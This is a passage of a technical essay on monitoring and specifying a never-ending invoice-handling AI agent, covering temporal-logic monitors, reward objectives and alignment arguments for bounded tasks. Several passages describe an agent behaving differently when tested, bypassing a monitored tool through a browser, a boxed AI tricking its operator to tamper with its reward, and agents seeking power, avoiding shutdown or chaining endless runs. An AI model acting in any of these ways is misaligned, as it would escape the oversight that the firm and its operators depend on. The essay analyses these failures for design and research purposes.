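Even under the stricter definition, a monitor for a monitorable specification can miss some violations. The firm's whole specification, with all its clauses joined by "and", is monitorable because, after any log, the agent could still violate it by paying some invoice twice. A monitor for the joint specification will detect the double payment, but it will never flag an agent for sending no reports.

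### What a deadline changes

The usual remedy is a deadline. Suppose the firm requires an answer within five days:

```
G (receive_i → F≤5 days (pay_i ∨ dispute_i ∨ escalate_i))
```

Ordinary LTL counts steps and not days, so this formula needs a timed version of the logic, for which Bauer and colleagues also define the three verdicts. Here is how they come out as two invoices pass through the firm:

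| Latest entry in the log | Every invoice answered eventually | Every invoice answered within five days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0: invoice 417 arrives | undecided | undecided |
| Day 2: invoice 418 arrives | undecided | undecided |
| Day 3: the agent pays 417 | undecided | undecided |
| Day 7 passes with no answer to 418 | undecided | violated |
| Day 9: the agent pays 418 | undecided | violated |

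The deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) draws the same contrast for access to shared resources. Requiring that nobody is denied the resource forever is not a safety property, but requiring that nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds is.

The new clause is also stricter than the old one, which the payment on day 9 would have satisfied. No deadline makes the two equivalent. An agent that takes one day to answer its first invoice, two days for its second, three for its third and so on answers every invoice, but it eventually exceeds any fixed deadline.

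The five-day deadline also means the firm has to change its assumptions. It was enough before to assume that the bank would eventually accept a valid payment, but the bank may now accept it on day six, after the deadline. The agent can still meet the deadline by escalating, so a tight deadline favours an agent that hands its work back to people. A stop order that lasts more than five days is a worse problem, because the Stop clause forbids every kind of answer while the deadline requires one. The original clauses were compatible on the assumption that a "resume" always comes eventually. That assumption is no longer enough, because the "resume" may come after the deadline. The firm would have to pause the five-day clock while a stop order is in force.

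The monitor also needs its own clock. If it runs only when the agent writes to the log, it will never detect that a crashed agent has missed a deadline. Schneider handles this by making the passage of time an event in the trace.

Even with a deadline, no finite log can confirm the clause, because the agent may always answer the next invoice late. But the deadline makes an "undecided" verdict somewhat informative. As Bauer and colleagues point out, if a monitor for a safety property never reaches "violated", the property holds. Each month without a violation therefore rules out some of the ways the agent could have broken the clause. A monitor for the original clause, which had no deadline, gives the same output whether the agent answers every invoice or none.

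A deadline also limits what a test of a given length can show. In a 30-day test, an invoice that arrives on day 27 may still be open at the end without being late. Only invoices from the first 25 days are sure to be either answered in time or overdue.

### Treating a finite trace as the whole story

Testers can avoid the verdict "undecided" by evaluating a formula as if the trace ended where the log does. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) says that people working on automated planning and business processes have often used LTL this way, with little discussion of the consequences. The finite-trace version keeps the syntax of LTL but gives the trace a last step. G and F apply only up to that step, and X p is false there because no step follows it.

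This changes the meaning of GF p, which on an infinite trace means that p is true infinitely often. On a finite trace, it requires that from every step, p is true then or later. Nothing follows the last step, so p must be true there, and that is enough because every other step comes before it. GF p therefore means only that p is true at the last step. FG p, which on an infinite trace means that p is true from some point on forever, means the same thing as GF p on a finite trace.

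Applying this to the Reports clause gives nonsensical results. Suppose an agent has sent a report every Friday for three years. It passes if the log ends with Friday's report, but fails if the log ends one event later, with an incoming invoice. Another agent that sent no reports for three years, and then one as the last event of the test, also passes. The formula is unchanged, but it now requires only that the log end with a report, rather than placing a requirement on the agent's whole future.

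De Giacomo and Vardi note that formulas of the form G (p → F q) remain meaningful on finite traces. On a finite trace, the Settlement clause requires the agent to have answered every invoice before the record ends. But even an excellent agent fails if an invoice arrives in the last minute. The tester can avoid this by sending no new invoices near the end so the agent can catch up, though the test then doesn't cover an inbox that keeps filling.

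Finite-trace logic suits executions that really do end. Amjad and colleagues reject it for monitoring because there the behaviour is still infinite, and only the observation is finite. For the invoice agent, this suggests using both versions. A single run ends, so the firm can sensibly require that every payment appear in the ledger before the run is over:

```
G (pay_i → F record_i)     on the finite trace of one run
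```

*LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) covers checking such formulas while the execution can still continue. A prefix is possibly good if some extension satisfies the formula, necessarily good if every extension does, and necessarily bad if none does. After the payment but before the ledger entry, the run does not yet satisfy the formula but is possibly good, because the entry can still come. If the run ends without the entry, the violation is final. The endless sequence of runs still requires the original semantics, with its undecided verdicts.

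### What a monitor can prevent

A monitor between the agent and its tools can halt the agent as well as output verdicts. Schneider studied monitors that halt a program when it is about to violate a requirement, as many operating-system protections do. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

His argument starts from the fact that the monitor observes only one execution, so it can enforce only requirements that each execution meets or fails on its own. The monitor also cannot allow a violation on the assumption that the program will repair it later, because it has no information about future steps and the program might stop first. And if it rejects an execution, it must do so after finitely many steps. A requirement that fits all these conditions is a safety property.

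Schneider gives the example of a seller who, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce this by blocking any other action, but it cannot make the seller provide the service, and a seller who stops breaks no rule. Likewise, halting the invoice agent can prevent a wrong payment but cannot make one that the agent has missed.

There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce by halting the agent. It can detect a missed five-day deadline but cannot prevent it, because time keeps passing after the agent halts. If the firm set the limit at 5,000 of the agent's steps instead of five days, the monitor could enforce it by halting the agent before step 5,001, but the supplier would be no better off.

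The proof also assumes that the monitor detects every relevant action and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. Schneider observes that a rule about sending messages covers only the listed ways to send one, and some ways may be hidden deep in the system. If the invoice agent can open a web browser, a monitor on its payment tool will not detect a transfer the agent makes through the bank's website.

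*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that monitors able to intervene in more ways can enforce more requirements. The paper's edit automata can suppress a program's actions and insert others. The paper requires such a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always satisfies the requirement. The monitor must also be transparent, meaning that it leaves the effect of already acceptable behaviour unchanged, which rules out a monitor that suppresses everything.

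A monitor can hold back a program's actions while the program carries on as if they had happened, then release them once the actions so far form an acceptable sequence. This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, for which an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are acceptable. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the requirement that a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. The monitor withholds all the program's actions until the audit comes, but it doesn't make the program perform the audit. If the audit never comes, none of the actions are released, so this works only because the requirement allows a program to do nothing.

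The firm could use this method to keep its ledger consistent with its payments. The monitor would hold each payment until the agent had written the matching ledger entry, then release both.

The method does not work for the Settlement clause. Ligatti and colleagues consider the similar requirement that a program eventually close every resource it opens. A program might behave like this forever:

```
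open 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3, ...
```

The program eventually closes everything it opens, so the infinite trace is acceptable. But after the first step something is always open, so a monitor that waited until nothing was open would hold back the program's actions forever. Invoices at a busy firm overlap in the same way.

When an agent deals with people, its monitor also cannot pretend to have sent an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether the email should have gone out, because no reply will come unless the email is really sent. Ligatti and colleagues use this example. In a dispute with a supplier, the monitor therefore has to make its judgement before the first message is sent, when the least is known about where the exchange will lead.

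Inserting actions is more useful once there is a deadline. If an invoice is still unanswered late on the fifth day, the monitor can escalate it without the agent's help. To do this, it has to act at a set time instead of waiting for the agent's next action. This also makes the monitor slightly less transparent, since the agent might have been about to pay.

### Requirements that compare traces

All the requirements so far apply to each trace separately. In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on the whole set of traces that a system can produce. A property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets.

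Schneider had already defined security policies this broadly in 2000 to include restrictions on the flow of information. Suppose a program must not reveal a secret number through its output. One execution with secret 7 and output 12 doesn't show whether the secret affects the output, because that depends on what the output would have been with a different secret.

One way to recognise such a requirement is to consider what happens if the system loses some of its possible traces. A property that every trace had still holds for those that remain, but a hyperproperty may no longer hold. Average response time over all executions is one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples. Suppose the invoice agent has two equally likely traces, one in which it answers every invoice in one day and another in which it takes nine days. The average is five days, so the agent meets a limit of five. Without the fast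 trace, the average is nine and the agent fails, although the slow trace has not changed. The firm can work out the average over the invoices in a single log, but that average covers only one trace, and whether the agent meets the limit also depends on the others.

The requirement that an agent behave the same way in testing and in use is also a hyperproperty. One way to state it is that any two trajectories with the same inputs, apart from signs that the agent is being tested, must contain the same actions. No single trajectory can violate this. If the agent correctly escalates an unapproved invoice during a test, that trajectory doesn't show what it would do with the firm's real money. If the agent pays the same invoice in real use, the two trajectories together violate the requirement. The two finite records work like a bad prefix, because nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

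This only works if the agent always does the same thing in the same situation. A language model may escalate an invoice in one test and pay it in another. The requirement then has to concern how often the agent takes each action. To compare the frequencies, the firm needs many trajectories with signs of testing and many without. The two sets must match in everything else, including the notes and ledger that the agent has built up. More test trajectories alone will not help, because they supply only one side of the comparison.

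## Reward objectives for agents whose task never ends

A temporal-logic formula only classifies traces as acceptable or unacceptable. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical score called a reward after each step. The objective is to maximise these rewards over time.

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The rewards from one episode of an episodic task have a finite sum, but a continuing task, such as managing a warehouse's stock or handling a firm's invoices, never ends, so the sum of its rewards may be infinite.

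### Three ways to add up rewards

If r0, r1, r2 and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the main objectives are the expected values of these quantities:

```
total reward            r0 + r1 + r2 + ...
discounted reward       r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + ...       (γ is at least 0 and below 1)
limit-average reward    the limit of (r0 + ... + r(T−1)) / T as T grows
```

Total reward can't rank agents in most continuing tasks. If one agent earns the firm $1 a day and another earns $2 a day, both totals are infinite. Discounting makes the sum finite by giving later rewards less weight. Limit-average reward gives every step the same weight, but the weight of any single step shrinks to nothing as T grows. A loss then counts for the following share of the same loss now, undiscounted:

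| When the loss occurs | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Limit average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Step 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 0 |
| Step 5,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% | 0 |

Suppose the invoice agent takes 100 steps a day. With γ = 0.99, a late fee due in 30 days has practically no weight, and with γ = 0.999 it has 5% of its full weight. Even with γ = 0.999, a wrong payment that a mistaken note causes three months later would count for about 0.01% of its cost, so the agent would neglect the quality of its notes.

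Limit-average reward has the opposite fault. A habit that costs the firm a dollar every day lowers the average, but a single $200,000 payment to a fraudster does not. A disastrous first year does not lower it either, if the agent performs well from then on.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain when a discount represents a real feature of the task. Discounted reward equals the expected total reward of an agent that has probability 1 − γ of being stopped by an outside event at each step. With γ = 0.99, the agent runs for an average of 100 steps, which is one day for the invoice agent. A discount can also represent interest, but γ = 0.99 would reduce the value of a dollar by 63% a day for this agent.

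### The dispute over discounting

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues against using discounted reward as the objective in continuing tasks. An optimal policy is usually defined as one with the highest discounted value from every state. Such a policy exists if a table can list a separate choice for each state. Large systems have too many states for a table, so they use neural networks or other approximations that can represent only some policies, and often none of these is best from every state. Suppose training can make an agent that processes invoices either quick or careful. The quick version does better when every invoice in the inbox is genuine, and the careful version does better when one is forged, so the definition doesn't rank them.

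One could rank policies by averaging their discounted values over the states, but this requires a weight for each state. Naik and colleagues object that putting all the weight on the starting state gives too much importance to the agent's early steps. If the weights are instead the shares of time the agent spends in each state, the discount factor γ doesn't affect the ranking. Every step then has the same expected reward, the long-run average r̄, so the discounted value is r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + ... = r̄/(1 − γ), which is highest for the policy with the highest average reward.

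Common algorithms such as Q-learning choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state rather than maximising that weighted average, so the discount does affect their behaviour. Naik and colleagues give the example of a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 later. Suppose that either choice brings the agent back to the same decision after five steps, and that the larger reward comes on the fifth. Waiting has the higher discounted value only if 2γ⁴ > 1, or γ is above about 0.84. But waiting earns twice the average reward whatever the value of γ, 0.4 per step against 0.2.

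In any finite MDP, a policy that is optimal for a high enough discount factor γ also maximises average reward. How high γ must be depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which designers usually don't know in advance, and most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

Dewanto and Gallagher agree that artificial discounts cause problems but also give reasons for using them. A discount makes the estimated values converge, because each round of the standard calculation shrinks their error by at least the factor γ. Without a discount, the basic calculation may not converge. Using an average-reward method also requires knowing or assuming whether the environment has separate regions that an agent can enter and never leave.

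They also point out that average reward can fail to distinguish policies that plainly differ. If a task ends and all later rewards are zero, every policy has an average of zero. This would apply to the invoice agent if its owner shut it down for good. A discount above the critical value still separates good policies from bad ones in this case. For γ near 1, discounted value is approximately g/(1 − γ) + b, where g is the average reward and b collects temporary gains and losses, so another remedy is to maximise g first and use b to break ties. The $200,000 fraud then counts against an agent only in a tie, so an agent that lost the money and afterwards earned a cent more per day would still rank above one that avoided the loss.

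Part of this dispute is about priorities. Discounted reward from a chosen starting state is a valid objective, but Naik and colleagues reject it because it favours the early part of the agent's life. A small firm that could go bankrupt after one bad month has reason to favour that early part.

### Goals that no reward expresses

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step, and found goals that no such reward can express. One is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

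The invoice firm could have a goal like this. Suppose it lets the agent date ledger entries by invoice or by payment, but not mix the two. It has two suppliers, whose invoices alternate whatever the agent does. A policy's value is then one amount for its choice with supplier A plus another for its choice with supplier B:

```
consistent policies:  (A invoice + B invoice) + (A payment + B payment)
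mixed policies:       (A invoice + B payment) + (A payment + B invoice)
```

Both lines add up the same four amounts. If the two consistent policies both have the highest value, the two mixed policies must have it too, so no Markov reward makes only the consistent ones optimal. The firm can solve this by adding the previous entry's date convention to the state and penalising any change from it.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that, for a known finite environment, constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They proved that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. An agent that runs for years may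 therefore need a different reward when its surroundings change.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a Markov reward can express a goal exactly when the goal meets five conditions. They define a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles between histories. Four of the conditions are the standard ones for expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Completeness means that every pair of options is ranked, possibly as equal, and transitivity rules out cycles. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

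The fifth condition is that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The goal about ledger dates breaks this condition, because the previous entry determines which choice is better next, and no factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference. When all five conditions hold, a history's worth is the reward for its first step t plus γ(t) times the worth of the rest, and the goal determines the discount γ(t).

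Goals with a limit on some average quantity can break independence. Suppose the firm wants the agent to handle as many invoices as possible while making at most one wrong payment a month in expectation:

| Option | Invoices a month | Expected wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1 |
| B | 800 | 2 |
| C | 100 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 300 | 0.5 |
| Coin flip between B and C | 450 | 1 |

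The firm prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. Both coin flips stay within the limit, so the firm prefers the one that includes B. Bowling and colleagues' result implies that no Markov reward expresses this goal. Bowling and colleagues also show that penalising variable outcomes can violate the condition about time, though adding history to the state can fix this violation. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines such goals under a fixed discount, along with modal goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

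### Turning temporal logic into rewards

A reward can express more if it depends on a record of the past. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way to derive one from a temporal-logic formula:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that reads the trace.
2. Combine the automaton's state with the environment's state.
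3. Attach rewards to the steps of the combined system.
4. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on it.

For the Single payment clause, the automaton only has to record whether the agent has paid an invoice zero times, once or more than once. The reward can then depend on whether a payment is a repeat.

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) addresses omega-regular goals, a class that includes everything linear temporal logic (LTL) can express. Such a goal can be represented by an automaton that accepts a trace if it visits certain states infinitely often while reading the trace. Hahn and colleagues reduced satisfying the goal to reaching a target state, which standard algorithms can learn to do without a model of the environment.

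Such a reduction can work as a lottery. For the Reports clause, each report has a small probability of winning a prize and ending the game. An agent that reports forever is certain to win eventually. If the probability is 1%, an agent that sends 50 reports and then stops wins 39% of the time. If it is 0.01%, that agent wins 0.5% of the time. The lottery therefore matches the clause only in the limit, as the probability approaches zero.

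Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, gives the right optimal policy for "eventually reach the goal" in every environment. Discounting can undervalue a route that is sure to reach the goal but very slow. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A route that works immediately 90% of the time and otherwise fails forever is worth about 0.9, while a route that always works but takes 1,000 steps on average is worth about 0.09. An agent maximising this reward would therefore choose the quick route, even though the slow one is more likely to reach the goal. A similar proof covers safety requirements.

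Limit-average reward works for both kinds of requirement if an automaton supplies a memory:

```
eventually reach the goal:   0 per step before reaching it, 1 per step forever after
never break the rule:        1 per step before a violation, 0 per step forever after
```

Every trace then has an average reward of 1 or 0, so the expected average is the probability of meeting the requirement. A single unapproved payment now reduces the average to 0 because the automaton records it permanently, whereas it had no effect on an ordinary limit average. But after one violation the average stays at 0 whatever the agent does, so this reward does not discourage a second.

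The method fails for "infinitely often". Suppose each report earns 1 and every other step earns 0. An agent certain to report once every 1,000 steps averages 0.001 and satisfies GF report, the formula for reporting infinitely often. Another agent either reports at every step or never reports, with equal probability. Its expected average is higher, at 0.5, but it has only a 50% chance of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues proved that every reward automaton that reads only the events named in the formula has this problem in some environment.

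Earlier work left open whether an automaton built for the environment's particular states and actions could translate temporal-logic goals into rewards while preserving optimality. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards* (NeurIPS 2024) offered such a translation. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues this work, using average reward for both temporal-logic goals and goals about long-run averages.

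### Why finite experience gives no guarantee

Even with the right objective, an agent has to learn how its environment responds. The usual standard for learning is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For any chosen error ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must produce a policy within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

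Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL goal is learnable in this sense exactly when some fixed number of steps always decides it. Their smallest counterexample has three states: a start, a good state and a bad state. The agent has two actions and has to reach the good state eventually. It may be in either of two environments:

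```
                 environment 1                      environment 2
action 1    good state with probability p,     bad state with probability p,
            otherwise stay at the start        otherwise stay at the start
action 2    bad state with probability p,      good state with probability p,
            otherwise stay at the start        otherwise stay at the start
```

Once the agent enters the good or bad state, it stays there unless the experimenter resets it during learning. Repeating the right action is certain to take the agent to the good state, and repeating the wrong one to the bad state. Until the agent first leaves the start, it can only guess which action is right.

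If each try has probability p of leaving the start, the chance of leaving at least once in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 1,000 tries, this is 63% if p is one in a thousand, but 0.1% if p is one in a million. Yang and colleagues derive a minimum of log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples, which for δ = 5% is about 2,300 when p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment.

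The choice matters just as much when p is small, because over an endless future even a one-in-a-million event is certain to happen. With discounting, the choice hardly matters when p is that small. If γ = 0.99, p = 0.000001 and reaching the good state gives a reward of 1, the right action is worth only about 0.0001 more than the wrong one, so a guess is nearly optimal. PAC algorithms exist for discounted reward partly because discounting gives the distant future almost no weight.

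The same two environments show that "never enter the bad state" is not learnable either. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety or for reaching a goal. An agent has no guarantee of learning to avoid safety violations from finite experience, even though a monitor can detect a violation when it happens. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on their example with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

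These theorems rule out only a guarantee that covers every environment, so an algorithm may still succeed in a particular one. If the firm knew that p was at least one in a thousand, it could calculate how many samples would be enough. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) also narrows the class of environments, to those without "maximal end components", regions where an agent can stay forever. Other methods return a policy with whatever error bound they can establish, but Yang and colleagues note that this bound may be useless.

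Another solution is to change the goal so that its success or failure is known after a fixed number of steps. The five-day deadline alone doesn't do this, because it still applies to every future invoice. For the goal "Answer every invoice that arrives this year within five days", success or failure is known in just over a year, so it meets this requirement if the model's steps represent units of time.

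### Agents that never stop learning

Yang and colleagues' algorithms learn first and then output a policy. In some continuing tasks, any fixed policy eventually does worse than one that keeps changing. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also by Abel and colleagues, defines a problem as continual if none of the best agents ever stop learning.

The definition makes "stop learning" precise by using a basis, a chosen set of fixed behaviours, each of which may respond to the history so far. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) says informally that the basis generates a set of agents if each agent can be understood as switching between these behaviours according to some learning rule. An agent reaches the basis, and so stops learning, if it eventually adopts one of these behaviours permanently. In a continual problem, none of the best agents ever stops learning. Abel and colleagues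 show that traditional multi-task reinforcement learning and continual supervised learning are special cases.

Whether a problem is continual depends on which fixed behaviours are in the basis. Suppose the invoice agent uses a language model that never changes and keeps revising its notes about suppliers. If each behaviour in the basis is the model with one particular set of notes, the agent never stops learning. But if the basis includes the model together with its procedure for revising notes, the agent is a single fixed behaviour and counts as having stopped learning from the start. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, also says that changing the set of policies or the learning rule can turn a continual problem into one that isn't.

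The choice affects how long a firm's test results remain valid. If the firm tests the model with today's notes, the results may not apply next week if the agent's behaviour changes. If it tests the whole procedure, the results apply for as long as the procedure stays the same, but the test has to run long enough for the notes to change.

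## Arguments in alignment theory for and against giving AI only bounded tasks

The firm might avoid some of these difficulties by giving its agent only tasks that end. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have debated this approach for years, mostly for systems far more capable than an agent that pays invoices. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that highly intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. They would have reasons to stay in operation, keep their final goals unchanged, become more intelligent and acquire resources, because these help with almost any final goal. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

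His argument about staying in operation starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future". An agent that still exists later can do more to achieve such a goal, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. An agent whose goal concerns only the next ten minutes has much less to gain from still running the next day. Much of the case for bounded tasks depends on this difference.

### Designs that keep the work finite

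Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes several forms that a very capable AI might take. *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading guide to the book, explains that an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for another, and a sovereign autonomously pursues objectives that may be long-range. People can ask an oracle for a blueprint and examine it before building anything. With a genie, they can at least reconsider between commands.

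Bostrom sees little difference between genies and sovereigns, and the invoice agent resembles both. Like a genie, it does one job and then waits. Like a sovereign, it doesn't need a command for each job, because the owner's original instruction covers every future invoice. Bostrom also thinks that each form could more or less emulate the others. If an owner keeps asking an oracle "What should I do next?" and always follows the answer, the oracle is in effect acting as a sovereign.

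In a passage the reading guide quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an oracle would need goals, because it would still have to plan what to learn and search a huge space of possible answers. A short answer can therefore come from a process that is hard to keep within limits.

Yudkowsky saw advantages in limited tasks. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle any kind of problem, that would pursue only short-term goals set by its users. It could finish each task once and for all, within a limited space and time and with limited effort, and it could ask the user about anything unclear. In *Limited AGI*, he adds that such a system might need only limited powers. Its developers could then prevent a dangerous search from running, instead of relying on it to return a harmless answer. But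 he warns that more power is useful for almost everything, so there would be many places where developers had to counteract the system's tendency to seek it. Withholding one ability may also fail if the system can derive it from more general ones. For example, an agent with a web browser can make a payment without a payment tool.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether highly capable AI has to be an agent with goals of its own. Developers today build AI services that perform tasks such as translation, and he expected a growing collection of these services to reach superintelligent levels. One service would be the development of new services, so progress would not depend on an agent that rewrites itself. Each service would deliver a bounded result using bounded resources.

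Drexler also used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to limit Bostrom's claim about power-seeking. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. A very intelligent system could therefore have a bounded goal, and Drexler argued that some goals give no reason to seek power. A translation system, for example, could know a great deal about the world and still only translate. He did not regard AI services as safe in themselves, because they could empower bad actors or help someone develop a dangerous agent. He also thought researchers needed to study further how to prevent a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

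### Rewarding one episode at a time

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the idea of a bounded goal into an algorithm, which they call BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn nothing. The argument for safety has four steps:

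1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward for the current episode.
2. Its actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
3. By then, BoMAI has already received every reward for that episode.
4. Gaining power in the outside world therefore cannot increase the reward it is maximising.

A later paper on the design, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), presents it as an exception to instrumental convergence.

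BoMAI learns how its surroundings work by assigning probabilities to many possible models of the world and updating those probabilities with the history of all past episodes. It plans with the most probable model. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, which is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proved that in the long run BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true world is among BoMAI's models and that the mentor's policy is among those it considers. Nobody could run the algorithm, since it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. It is meant as a guide for designing practical systems later.

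The four steps show that outside power is useless to BoMAI, but its model of the world could be wrong about this. Suppose the computer stores each reward in a memory cell. In one model, the reward is the number the operator typed, and in another it is the number in the cell. Both models fit all past experience if nobody has tampered with the cell. If BoMAI plans with the memory-cell model, it has a reason to trick the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that changes the stored number.

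To exclude such models, BoMAI gives a model a lower initial probability the more memory it needs during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies the probability by a factor β below 1, so with β = 1/2, ten extra units reduce it about a thousandfold. The safety proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which rewards depend on the outside effects of the current episode needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually stops using such models for good approaches 1 as β approaches zero. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter support the assumption by showing that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard. This evidence is weak because the assumption is about models of the whole world.

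The guarantee has the form FG safe, meaning that from some episode on, BoMAI always plans with a harmless model. The theorem does not specify which episode that is, and no log can confirm that it has been reached. BoMAI is also rewarded for convincing the operator, so its answers are correct only as far as the operator can tell. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter do not consider this failure dangerous, so they think people could keep adjusting the system until it works. They would not accept that approach for a failure that threatened humanity's existence.

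BoMAI's objective ends with each episode, but BoMAI continues forever and keeps what it has learned. The invoice agent could likewise be rewarded separately for each run, but it could not have BoMAI's sealed room, because its job is to act in the outside world. Since its reward would depend only on the current run, it would also have no reason to leave accurate notes for later runs. Steep discounting causes the same problem.

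### Goals to achieve and goals to maintain

Theories of rational agents distinguish between achievement goals and maintenance goals. An achievement goal is to bring about some condition p, written F p in temporal logic. The agent drops the goal when it believes that p is true or has become impossible. A maintenance goal is to keep p true (G p) or to restore p whenever it fails (G (¬p → F p)). Some agents act on a maintenance goal only after p has failed, while others act when they predict that it will.

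"Pay invoice 417" is an achievement goal, which is finished once the invoice is paid. Keeping a ledger accurate and guarding a computer network against intruders are maintenance goals, which have no point of completion, no matter how many years the agent succeeds at them.

A firm can divide security monitoring into shifts. If a shift runs from midnight to eight, whether anyone broke in during it is settled by eight. But suppose an intruder copies a password on Monday without setting off an alarm and uses it on Thursday. Thursday's guard may need Monday's records to recognise the danger, so the shifts have to share stored information. Each shift is still a bounded task, but the work as a whole is unbounded.

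### Why a task with an end may not end

An achievement goal does not guarantee that the agent will stop either. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips and which maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check raises expected utility by less than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the agent has no better use for its resources, it never stops checking and keeps acquiring resources for more checks.

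Suppose the invoice agent's only goal is to pay invoice 417 correctly, that success is worth $1,000 to it, and that the chance of an undetected error is 1%. If each check finds and corrects half the remaining errors, the first check is worth $5, the second $2.50 and the tenth just under a cent. The agent therefore stops after nine checks if each costs a cent, but keeps checking forever if they are free.

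The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that extra effort doesn't count against the agent's objective. *Superintelligence 12*, another part of the reading guide, gives the book's ten-paperclip version without this assumption, so more certainty is always better than stopping. Bostrom's earlier paper also notes that acquiring resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily acquire and use them. Every token today's agents use costs money, but this affects an agent's choice to continue only if its objective includes the bill. Discounting alone doesn't solve the problem because, as Bostrom points out, it reduces the present cost of future acquisitions by the same factor as their benefit.

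Changing the objective can help stop an agent from checking its work endlessly. An agent that drops its goal once it is 99.9% sure of success has no reason to check further. A deadline also works. If the goal is to have paid the invoice by five on Friday, checking after that can't affect whether the payment was on time. Before the deadline, though, the agent could still use far more resources than the job requires, so it also needs a limit on resources.

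Neither remedy covers a chain of tasks in which each run schedules the next. For example, the invoice agent might end a run by setting a timer to check a payment tomorrow, and tomorrow's run might do the same. The checking would then continue indefinitely even though each run ends. Anthropic's limitless cycle of runs has this structure, and so does Cockshott and Michaelson's Turing machine that returns to its starting state instead of halting.

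The firm could attach a counter to each event. An invoice arrives with the number 5, each follow-up event gets a number one lower than the event that caused it, and an event numbered 0 can't create another. If each run can create at most three follow-ups, one invoice can cause at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 runs. The surrounding code would have to assign the numbers, because a model that assigned its own could start again at 5.

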